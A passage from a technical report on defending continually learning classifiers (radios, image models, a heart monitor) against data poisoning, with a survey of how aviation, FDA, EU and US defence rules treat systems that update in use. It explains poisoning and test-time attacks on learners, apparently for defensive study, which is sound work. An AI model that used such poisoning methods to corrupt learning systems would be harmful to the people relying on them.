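Lowering the gain also reduces the effect of one false example, but it doesn't cure sustained poisoning. Suppose a share ε of the observations carries a fixed false value a, and the rest average m. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − g of the old estimate and takes a fraction g of the new observation, so the long-run average estimate E must satisfy

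E = (1 − g)E + g × [(1 − ε)m + εa]

The gain cancels out, leaving

E = (1 − ε)m + εa

for any gain between 0 and 1. If a radio setting really delivers 90 packets out of 100, and one report in ten falsely says 0, the estimate averages 81. With a gain of 0.8, it drops below 20 after each false report and then recovers. With a gain of 0.01, it stays close to 81 all the time. The lower gain only makes the wrong estimate steadier.

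Capping the error used in each update helps as long as most observations are genuine. Suppose the true value is 0 and one reading in ten is 100. Without a cap, the estimate averages 10. With a cap of 2 and a low gain, the estimate E settles at about 0.22, where the pull of the genuine readings (0.9 × E) equals that of the false ones (0.1 × 2). If more than half of the readings are false, they outweigh the genuine ones and the estimate drifts to near 100.

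*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves that limiting how far each update moves the weights can't always protect a common class of learners from poisoned data. These learners update on whole datasets rather than single examples, and each update minimises the error on the new dataset plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The attacker knows the model and the data, and poisons a fixed share of the datasets. If the poison shifts the average of the data, even by a limited amount, then in some cases no choice of penalty guarantees that the model ever converges on the right answer. The false data look statistically the same as a genuine change, so a penalty strong enough to keep them out would keep out the genuine change too.

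Hu and Duan prove convergence when the attacker poisons only a finite number of datasets, however long the learning continues. Their defence has to identify the poisoned dataset, and the size of an update isn't enough to do this. If a poisoned dataset moves a weight from 0 to 10 and the next genuine one moves it back to 0, both steps are equally large. The defence therefore compares the last two updates after removing the effect of everything earlier, and rejects a dataset if this comparison flags it.

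Their defence assumes that the best weights for successive genuine datasets stay close together. A large real change would therefore look like an attack. The guarantee also applies to the model's eventual state, but a radio may have to use the model immediately after a poisoned update.

### Medians and screening

*MedBN* (2024) defends against the Distribution Invading Attack by replacing the batch mean in each normalisation layer with the median, the middle value. An attacker can shift a mean by any amount with a single extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as they are the majority.

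In the earlier example, ten hostile images out of 200 raised a channel's mean from 6 to 7 and its standard deviation from 1 to about 4.5. If the genuine values follow a normal distribution, the median rises only to about 6.07. But the spread still rises to about 4.6, because the method calculates it from the squared distances of all the values. The layer then converts a value of 7 to +0.2, compared with 0 under the ordinary method and +1 without an attack. A median-based measure of spread would also resist the attack, but the researchers found that it lowered accuracy substantially.

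The table shows their results for a network that recomputes its statistics from each batch but takes no training step. An attack succeeds if the network gives a chosen genuine image the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Hostile images | Attack success with mean | Attack success with median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 of 200 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
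| CIFAR-100-C | 40 of 200 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 of 200 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The protection is large and the drawback is small on two of the three datasets. The protection weakens as the share of hostile images grows, and attacks using 80 hostile images out of 200 still succeeded in 38% of trials on CIFAR-10-C. In an experiment with street scenes, the median stopped all the targeted attacks when one image in each batch of three was hostile. In a batch of one, the median has no majority of genuine values to rely on, because a hostile image supplies every value in the channel.

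Filters that skip uncertain images do little to keep hostile ones out, as the attacks on EATA and SAR showed. In the *MedBN* experiments, hostile images made up 20% of each batch and still made up at least 15% of what remained after two filters of this kind. A new object often produces an uncertain prediction, so such a filter can discard images of new objects while keeping hostile ones. Screening for inputs unlike earlier ones would catch crude attacks, but it would also reject the first example of anything new.

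Another option is to change the normalisation statistics slowly. With a gain of 0.2, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C fell from 83.9% to 18.2%, about as low as with the median. When the attacker tried to lower overall accuracy instead, the slow method had an error rate of 21.7% if only one batch contained hostile images and 28.8% if every batch did. At most part of this increase comes from damage accumulating across batches, because the error rate of a network that carries no statistics from batch to batch also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%.

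### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several predictions so that no single one decides the result. Koziak and Guo's software, published in June 2026, combines the predictions for each image and four altered copies, weighting them by agreement. The changes to each copy include some blurring or smoothing, because hostile changes often consist of fine detail that smoothing weakens.

They tested it with Tent on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker prepared the hostile images on a surrogate network. The table gives average accuracy over the four kinds of picture.

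| Method | No hostile images | Half hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with median normalisation | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with equally weighted copies | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Tent with the full ensemble | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Median normalisation made no useful difference in this test. This is consistent with the earlier results, because at least half of each batch was hostile and the attack mainly made the network misclassify the hostile images themselves. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gave most of the benefit with little extra computation. The full ensemble added four points when every image was hostile, but the network has to process five versions of each image. Using two copies instead of four gave most of the gain and took about three times the original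 computation.

The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by less than a point in the table, but by about five points on two parts of another collection, OfficeHome. A more serious weakness appeared when Koziak and Guo simulated an attacker who targeted the defended model directly and allowed for the random alterations. Accuracy on the paintings fell to between 13% and 18%, and then to about 6–7% when the attacker used more computation. The defence therefore works against attackers who prepare images on another network, but offers little protection against those who can use the defended model itself.

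The ensemble can accept a new object, since the object may look much the same in every copy, but smoothing can erase new fine detail. The method also can't run unchanged on one image, because it measures agreement across a batch of 64 and divides by the spread within the batch, which is zero for a single image.

Another kind of ensemble provably limits the influence of each example. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that divide the training data among several models and combine their predictions. Suppose 11 models vote on each signal, and each new example trains only one of them. If the vote is 8 to 3, two poisoned examples can reduce the majority to 6 to 5 but can't reverse it. The drawback is that developers have to train and run 11 models.

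If a proof shows that no single false example can change an answer, then no single true example can change it either. For example, if all 11 models mislabel a new radar, the radio needs at least six sightings, each sent to a different model, before the majority labels it correctly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a similar limit on probabilities. Researchers developed it so that a trained model would reveal little about whether any one person's record was in the data. Take any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results. The definition that Sosnin and colleagues give requires that

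chance with one dataset ≤ eᵇ × (chance with the other) + δ

Here b sets how much one record can affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Training software usually meets the condition by capping each example's effect and adding random noise.

Suppose b is 1 and δ is 0, so one record can multiply a probability by at most 2.7. If the radio has a 1% chance of learning a dangerous rule without a poisoned example, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. But if the radio has a 1% chance of recognising a new radar without an example of it, one true example can also raise that chance to at most 2.7%. Raising it to 90% requires b to be at least 4.5, since e to the power of 4.5 is 90. A poisoned example could then also raise the chance of learning the dangerous rule from 1% to 90%.

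The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With b at 1, ten of them could multiply a probability by about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. If the designer lowers b to 0.1, ten examples can multiply it by at most about 2.7, but each true example then has almost no effect.

The noise is another drawback. In the capped rule above, two different examples can lead to estimates up to 3.2 apart. The standard method for a b of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, nearly three times the largest movement an example can cause. The method suits training on big datasets better because many examples share the noise in larger batches. Sosnin and colleagues note that private training can introduce harmful biases, and they describe its guarantees against poisoning as statistical and limited to some situations. It is unclear whether anyone has measured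 how much differential privacy impairs a system that learns from single examples in operation.

### Evidence from outside the example

A developer can let an example have its full effect if independent evidence shows that it is true. One source of evidence is the identity of the sender. A friendly radio can attach to each report a code computed from the report and a secret key, so that the receiver can detect forgeries. If the code also covers a serial number, the receiver can notice when someone has repeated, withheld or reordered reports. Checking a short code takes microseconds on a modern processor.

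The code identifies the sender but doesn't show whether the report is true. A friendly radio fooled by a decoy will still sign its mistaken report, and an attacker who has stolen the key can sign a false one. Hostile radars don't sign their transmissions, so accepting only signed examples would exclude every direct observation of a new threat. Authentication therefore suits labels, reports from other machines and entries in an assistant's memory better than raw signals.

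A second sensor can confirm an example whose source is unknown. Suppose 10 out of 100 surprising examples are false, and the second sensor confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, the system then accepts 72 true examples and half a false one. The share of false examples falls from 10% to 0.7%, but the system also rejects 18 true ones. If an attacker can fool both sensors half the time, five false examples get through and the false share is 6.5%.

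The 18 lost examples may be the ones that matter most. If the second sensor is a camera, it can't confirm a new radar beyond the horizon, so a rule that always requires confirmation would reject that radar every time. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, though the delay matters less if the system can respond cautiously in the meantime.

### Updates that expire

A provisional update takes effect at once but disappears after a set time unless something independent confirms it. Face ID's temporary additions to the stored face data work partly this way. Expiry is the only defence here that lets a true but unconfirmed example have its full effect immediately.

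Suppose a false record misleads a radio's classifier twice a minute. A permanent record keeps causing errors until someone finds it, whereas one that expires after ten minutes causes about 20. An attacker who wants a lasting effect then has to resend the false signal every ten minutes, which gives the defenders more chances to notice it and locate the transmitter. But expiry doesn't reduce the harm within those ten minutes, which may be far too long if the record makes the radio ignore a hostile radar.

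The confirmation has to come from outside the learner. If a matching signal were enough to renew a record, the decoy could renew its own record, and so could any genuine signal that the classifier mislabels because of that record. The software also has to keep provisional changes separate from permanent ones. Otherwise later updates build on the false record, and removing it requires a rollback.

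Expiry also discards true examples, but later than the other defences do. If a radio detects a rare radar once a week and its record of the radar expires in less than a week, the record will be gone each time the radar reappears, unless someone has confirmed it. The right lifetime depends on how long confirmation usually takes and how much damage a false record does per minute, and both differ between kinds of update. A label that makes the radio more cautious can safely last longer than one that makes it ignore a signal.

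### A certificate against attackers who watch

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper bound on what the best possible attack could achieve against a learner that keeps changing, which none of these worked examples shows. The attacker sees every model and example so far and chooses each poisoned example in response. Each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε and otherwise from the genuine source. The attacker can send anything within a permitted set, such as inputs that an outlier check would accept.

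Under the update rule F, the sequence of models is a Markov process, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The attacker's choices are the actions in this process, and the attacker wants to maximize the long-run average loss.

The bound uses a function that gives every possible model a score. Let C be the largest value, over all models and all permitted poisoned examples, of

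loss of the current model + expected score of the next model − score of the current model

Bose and colleagues prove that no attacker can push the long-run average loss above C. At every step, the loss is at most C plus the current score minus the expected next score. Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels every score except the first and the last. As long as the scores stay bounded, those two have a negligible effect on the average over a large number of steps.

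Any score function gives a valid bound, but some give much lower bounds than others. The defender's search for the lowest bound is the mathematical dual of the attacker's problem, which is to find the choices that raise the loss most. Under certain conditions, the lowest bound equals the highest loss the attacker can cause.

A small case shows how it works. Suppose the true value is 0 and genuine readings are always 0. One reading in ten comes from an attacker, who can send anything between −10 and 10. The gain is 0.5, the estimate is x and the loss is x². If the score is 1.6x² and the attacker sends 10, the expression above comes to

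−0.2x² + 0.8x + 4

This reaches its maximum of 4.8 when x is 2, and no other permitted reading gives a higher maximum. The average loss therefore can't exceed 4.8. An attacker who sends 10 at every opportunity causes an average loss of 4, so the bound is fairly tight.

The bound applies to the average loss, so the loss at any one moment can be much higher. A single poisoned reading moves the estimate from 0 to 5, where the loss is 25, more than five times the certified average. If the system makes its one critical decision at that moment, the certificate doesn't cover the harm. An attacker targeting only that decision would also behave differently from one trying to raise the average.

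### What the certificate covers

Bose and colleagues work out the bound for two tasks, estimating an average and classifying with a linear boundary. For the first, they simulated estimating 20 numbers at once and report that adding specially shaped random noise to each update lowered the error substantially. This is hard to explain from their update rule, because independent noise adds to the expected squared error, and an attacker who sees the whole history could ignore the noise and do at least as much harm as without it. The benefit may depend on the particular attack they simulated.

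For the second task, they trained classifiers to separate pairs of image categories, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with between 1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. They chose the step size and the penalty on large weights by computing certificates for other pairs, such as 4s and 9s. They ran three kinds of attack, including one that only reversed labels. As expected, the measured loss always stayed below the certified bound.

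They also tested a linear model that scores how helpful or correct a language model's answers are, using features from a pretrained network. Haigh recommends the same arrangement for radios, so a certificate of this kind could apply to a radio that retrains only its last layer.

But the certified classifiers learn slowly. The largest step size in the search was 0.005, and no example has a length of more than 1, so one example raises its own score by at most 0.005 when the weights start at zero. Training stops raising the score once it reaches 1, and the same example would have to arrive at least 200 times to get it that high. A step size large enough to learn from a single example would let a poisoned example change the classifier just as much, so the bound would have to rise.

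The certificate also assumes that genuine examples come from one fixed distribution. If that distribution isn't known in advance, Bose and colleagues choose settings that do well on average over similar distributions, which doesn't guarantee performance on the one the system actually encounters. A system learns in operation because the world changes, so a long-run average for an unchanging world applies to only part of the time it is in use. A burst of poisoned examples also breaks the assumption that they arrive independently, with the same probability each time.

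### Certificates for deep networks

Computing exactly how well a training set resists false labels is hard even for simple models such as linear classifiers. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that the problem is NP-complete for these classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. They compute upper and lower bounds instead.

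Sosnin and colleagues do something similar for neural networks. After each training step, their software computes a range for every weight that contains every value the weight could have reached if the attacker had changed up to a set number of examples. After training, a separate calculation checks whether any network with weights in those ranges would give a wrong answer. With the simplest version, training usually takes less than twice as long.

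The ranges can become too wide to be useful because the calculation assumes the worst case for each weight separately, even though no single set of poisoned examples could be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or less training. To see why, suppose a model estimates one number with a gain of 0.5, genuine readings are 0, and an attacker can change one reading per batch to anything between −10 and 10. With batches of 100, the estimate stays between −0.1 and 0.1. With batches of one, the range is −5 to 5 after the first update and −7.5 to 7.5 after the second, and it approaches −10 to 10 with further updates.

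Their guarantee also assumes that the order of the training data is fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who delays genuine examples. Work on certificates has continued in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone has produced a useful bound on poisoning for a deep network that learns online from single examples.

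A guarantee that protects only old abilities is easier to obtain. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region of weights within which a network provably keeps a chosen level of accuracy on earlier data. If an update takes the weights outside the region, the software moves them back inside. When the region is a box, with an allowed range for each weight, the software only has to clip each weight to its range. Finding the region is the slow part, but it can be done before deployment.

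The guarantee holds for any new data, so it covers an attacker who watches every update. It gives deep networks the kind of protection that a tester can get by keeping last-layer weights close to their tested values. In tests that included digits, photographs and hate-speech detection, the method prevented forgetting at least as well as the usual methods, which offer no guarantee. Because the region comes from a finite sample of earlier data, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

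Each new task that the network must not forget adds another region that the weights must stay inside. The overlap of these regions shrinks as tasks are added, so an update that would teach the network to recognise a new radar may fall outside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately give no guarantee about the new task, because an attacker may have chosen its data. A poisoned example can therefore still teach the network a false label for the new signal.

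Even the protection of old abilities applies only on average. Suppose a radio can identify 100 equally common types of radar, and the certificate guarantees 95% average accuracy across them. An attacker who finds the right point inside the region could make the radio misidentify every signal from five of those types, and the certificate would still hold.

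## What regulators accept from systems that keep learning

An approval normally covers one version of a product, and the maker must apply again before selling a significantly different version. The maker of a product that learns in operation can't reapply after every update, since the next update may come a second later. A regulator can refuse such products, or approve the update rule together with limits on the models it may produce. As of 7 October 2026, aviation regulators have no accepted route for approving products that learn in operation. US medical law and the European Union's AI Act allow for approving an update procedure, and US weapons policy requires new tests after changes.

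### Aviation

Of the official sources, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) most clearly distinguishes AI that stays fixed in use from AI that changes in use. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) calls the first "learned AI" and the second "learning AI". The maker of a learned model may collect data in service, retrain the model and release a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance before release. The FAA accepts that nobody can do this for every version of a learning system, and concludes that the assurance has to address the learning itself. This is close to Haigh's view that testers should validate the learning process.

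The FAA has no method yet for assuring AI that keeps learning in operation. In its 2024 roadmap, it called learning AI a lower priority and expected work on it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap is not a regulation, so it doesn't ban learning in operation, but an applicant would have to work out a method of assurance with the FAA from scratch.

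The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable for software unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else. It never treats the software itself as accountable. Its roadmap doesn't explain how the designer and the maintainer would divide the blame for an update that neither of them saw.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more detailed guidance, which also starts from fixed models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled data. They add that EASA excludes machine learning from items at design assurance levels A and B, the two highest of aviation's five levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

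None of EASA's newer texts is final. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, and a proposed Issue 03, from June 2026. Consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't mean accepting learning in operation. EASA doesn't mention learning in operation in the announcement, and it is unclear whether the final version will allow it.

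EASA also published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in November 2025. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The joint aviation standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324) excludes online learning. In slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee limits the first issue to non-adaptive models trained on labelled data, at level C or below. It lists preventing online learning as one of the ways the standard limits risk. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and neither category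 fits a radio that has learned a new signal since it was qualified.

The standard is still a draft. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue should add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that FAA is concerned that this draft emphasizes how developers build a model rather than the deployed model itself. FAA wants evidence such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and training data that cover the whole range of valid inputs. The last requirement is hard to meet when a model has just learned an unfamiliar signal, because the earlier data lacked that signal. To approve a learning system, FAA would therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about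 the process that produces the model, which it is reluctant to do even for fixed models.

Even fixed models are entering aviation slowly. Collins Aerospace chose a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes as an early test case because the pilot can ignore the advice and the function is at level D, the lowest with any effect on safety. Collins still had to negotiate a project-specific agreement with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable.

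### Predetermined change control plans in medicine

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception by allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the power to authorise plans comes from the statute.

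A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change and its expected effect on performance. It also specifies whether software or a person will make the change, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to improve the model with new data wouldn't qualify.

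The second part, which FDA calls the modification protocol, covers where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass and how users will learn about the change. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and can't release a version that doesn't meet them.

The third part, the impact assessment, compares the device with and without each change and sets out the benefits, the risks and how the tests control those risks. It must also consider the changes in combination. This is easy for three planned releases, but much harder for a device that may make thousands of small updates in an unpredictable order.

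All changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that does not follow the plan may need a new authorisation, and selling the changed device without one can break the law. The manufacturer is therefore responsible to FDA for an update even if software made it automatically.

The guidance covers automatic changes and changes that differ between devices, so it doesn't rule out learning in use. But it mostly addresses plans in which a manufacturer retrains a model, tests it and releases it. When FDA first discussed such plans in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same output each time for the same input. FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't record which ones learn in use. It is unclear whether FDA has authorised any device whose neural network keeps changing its own weights while treating or diagnosing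 patients.

If adaptive controllers count as learning, regulators have accepted a system that keeps learning after deployment. In May 2023, the FDA cleared the dosing software of the iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The user enters only a body weight at the start, and the software then keeps adjusting its doses to that person's glucose readings. It also adapts the dose for a usual-sized breakfast, for example, based on what happened after earlier breakfasts. After a few weeks, the pumps of two people of the same weight may behave quite differently.

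The main trial of this pump assigned 219 people to the pump and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. It therefore tested a learning process, with one fixed update rule that produced a different set of doses for each of the 219 people. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and didn't change with usual care. Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the pump (17.7 episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 10.8), but the trial was too small to show whether this was more than chance.

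The iLet is the best precedent for approving a procedure without examining each model it produces. But like the Kalman filter, it adjusts only a few quantities, and it can correct a bad dose estimate using the new measurement its glucose sensor provides every five minutes.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. High-risk is a legal category that includes many medical devices and some uses in areas such as policing and employment. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

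Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. A classifier that adds its own confident labels to its training data has such a loop, as does a radio that stops trying a setting after one bad result. Article 15 also calls for measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, but sets no numerical limits for either problem.

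Under Article 43, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". But if the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider (usually the developer) determined in advance don't count as substantial. The provider has to describe the changes and the resulting performance in the technical documentation for the first assessment, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

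This resembles FDA's plan but gives less detail about what the document must contain. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a provider can describe a procedure instead of its results. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refers to systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That supports approving a procedure, because nobody could list every model such a system might reach. But Article 43 also mentions performance, so a provider that described only the update rule, without setting a minimum performance for the updated system, would probably not qualify.

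The provider remains responsible for compliance. An organisation that uses the system and controls its input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, which matters more when the system learns from them. An organisation that itself makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties.

These rules don't apply yet. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) it took effect on 27 July 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the same two dates:

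| Type of high-risk system | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as certain biometric systems and systems for employment or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under EU product law, such as medical devices and radio equipment | 2 August 2028 |

Face unlock on a phone isn't in the first group, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

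The rules apply to systems already in service on these dates only if their design later changes significantly, which the recitals treat as equivalent to a substantial modification. A device sold before August 2028 that keeps learning in the way its maker described beforehand should therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, even if by 2030 its model has little in common with the one originally sold.

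According to Mondaq, the Act's requirements reach civil aviation through aviation law instead of applying directly. EASA bases its proposed specifications on Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15's duty to control feedback loops but not Article 43's exception for predetermined changes. EASA could write a similar exception into aviation rules, but the Act doesn't require it to.

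### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages private property. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The new directive treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

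A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within their control.

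Manufacturers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. The defence looks weak for a harmful runtime update, because researchers have known for years that learning systems can learn false labels, even if the manufacturer could not have predicted the particular update.

Someone else's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a defective device harms a patient after learning from a doctor's mistaken label or an attacker's poisoned example, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of it from the doctor's hospital or the attacker. The patient still has to show that the device lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, because causing harm doesn't by itself make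 a product defective.

Records of updates matter here because a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. A manufacturer that can't reconstruct the model in use on the day of an accident will also struggle to show that its update rule was working properly.

### US weapon systems

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires realistic testing before use and further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, but it doesn't ban learning in the field. After a change, testers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has damaged critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating states (modes in which the system can run) and test them as necessary.

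The directive separately requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An approved system needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A radar classifier might not need another review after learning one new category, but it might after learning a hundred.

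Much electronic warfare doesn't need the senior review, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. A jammer that chooses its own target radars can qualify, though it still has to meet the testing requirements. The exemption doesn't cover a classifier in a missile if its labels determine what the missile attacks.

The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander can meet that duty only with a reasonable understanding of what the weapon will do, and that is harder to have if the weapon learned something an hour earlier.

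The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, in December 2024. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI followed in February 2025. Both treat testing as continuing after a system enters service. It is unclear whether either would allow a programme to test an update rule once and then use whatever models the rule produces. If every update needs a regression test with people involved, a radio can't learn within milliseconds. An automatic regression test on board might satisfy the directive's wording, but someone would first have to persuade the testers that it checks the right things.

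### A device that adds a category from one example

Suppose a hospital heart monitor uses a frozen neural network to sort heartbeats into types and sounds an alarm for dangerous ones. Some patients have an unusual but harmless heartbeat that keeps setting off the alarm. A doctor can label one of these beats harmless, and the monitor then stores the beat's features as a new type for that patient and stays silent for close matches. A wrong label or a matching rule that is too loose could silence the alarm for a dangerous beat.

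The manufacturer can't list the models that this feature will produce, since each depends on a beat that nobody has recorded yet. It can specify what all of them must have in common. A plan might contain these conditions:

- The network stays frozen, and the match radius is fixed.
- Only a doctor can add a type, and each patient can have at most ten.
- The monitor compares each proposed type with 5,300 stored dangerous beats from different patients, and rejects the type if any of them match.
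- New types expire when the patient leaves hospital.
- The monitor records the example, the doctor's name and the result of the check.

The figure of 5,300 comes from the limit the manufacturer wants to prove. If a proposed type would silence more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous beats, the chance that it matches none of 5,300 independent dangerous beats is at most 0.5%. Over ten proposed types, the chance of accepting at least one that bad is at most 5%. With 500 features per beat, each check takes about 2.7 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in a few milliseconds.

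So a plan can specify a procedure without listing its results if it also states a property that the device can check after each update. But the stored beats come from other patients, so if this patient's dangerous beats look unusually like the harmless one, the check can pass and the alarm can still fail. To measure how often this happens, the manufacturer would need to test the whole procedure on recordings from several thousand patients. Doctors would label one beat from each patient, and testers would count the patients whose later dangerous beats go unnoticed.

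The table applies the rules to the monitor and to comparable updates that teach a classifier in an aircraft or a weapon to ignore a new kind of object or signal. The entries for the monitor are an interpretation of the rules, since no regulator has ruled on this example.

| Rules | Is the update allowed in use? | What must be fixed in advance | Who answers for a harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|
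| FDA change plan | Possibly, if FDA authorises the plan | The change, its tests and its expected impact | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Yes, if it counts as predetermined | The changes, the performance and the safeguards | The provider, with some duties for the hospital |
| EU product liability, from December 2026 | The directive doesn't decide this | Nothing | The manufacturer, if the product is defective |
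| Aviation guidance and draft standard | No accepted route | The whole model | The designer and the maintainer |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with further testing | The safety features that testers will recheck | The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |

The wording of the plan would matter a lot to FDA. A plan to "add a harmless variation for one patient" describes a specific change that the manufacturer can test. A plan to "add any new type of heartbeat" would let a doctor teach the monitor to diagnose a disease it was never authorised to diagnose, which would probably take the device outside its intended use.

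In aviation, the practical alternative to learning at runtime is to store the example so the manufacturer can use it in the system's next version. The aircraft stays predictable, but it repeats the same mistake until the new version arrives.

### Caution and the case for approving the procedure

Regulators are cautious mainly because a learning system can get worse after it passes its tests. The FAA lists three ways this could happen: the system may learn something anomalous, something inaccurate, or something true in one place that doesn't generalise. The aviation authorities also have little experience with machine learning of any kind. SAE International and EUROCAE say their limits protect against the uncertainty of new technology, and they expect to extend those limits step by step.

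The FAA also asks why a backup system that can guarantee safe behaviour isn't the primary system. The usual answer is that the backup does the job less well, by braking early or giving up the mission. A developer who gives that answer has to show that the learner's better performance is worth the added complexity, and that the guarantee for the backup is sound.

The developers' best reply is that a frozen system can also get worse as the world changes. A test score from last year is weak evidence of how a fixed classifier handles a radar that appeared last week. Regulators who count the errors that learning introduces should also count those it prevents.

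Suppose a frozen device makes two errors a day on a new condition until the manufacturer's next release. A correct runtime update removes both, and a wrong one adds ten a day. If q is the share of updates that are wrong, learning reduces average errors when 10q is less than 2(1 − q), so q has to be below one in six. If a wrong update instead adds 200 errors a day, or one error as harmful as 200 ordinary ones, q has to be below about 1% for learning to help.

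A regulator who wants to approve the procedure therefore needs a value of q measured under realistic conditions, including hostile examples, and a limit on the harm from one wrong update. The iLet's developers could provide such evidence because they ran a trial on hundreds of people. For radio and radar, regulators have no comparable published figure.

Developers could start collecting that evidence where failures do little harm. The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before moving to passenger flights. It had mainly fixed models in mind, but a small drone flying over an empty field and relearning how it moves after damage would be a sensible first case for a learning system.
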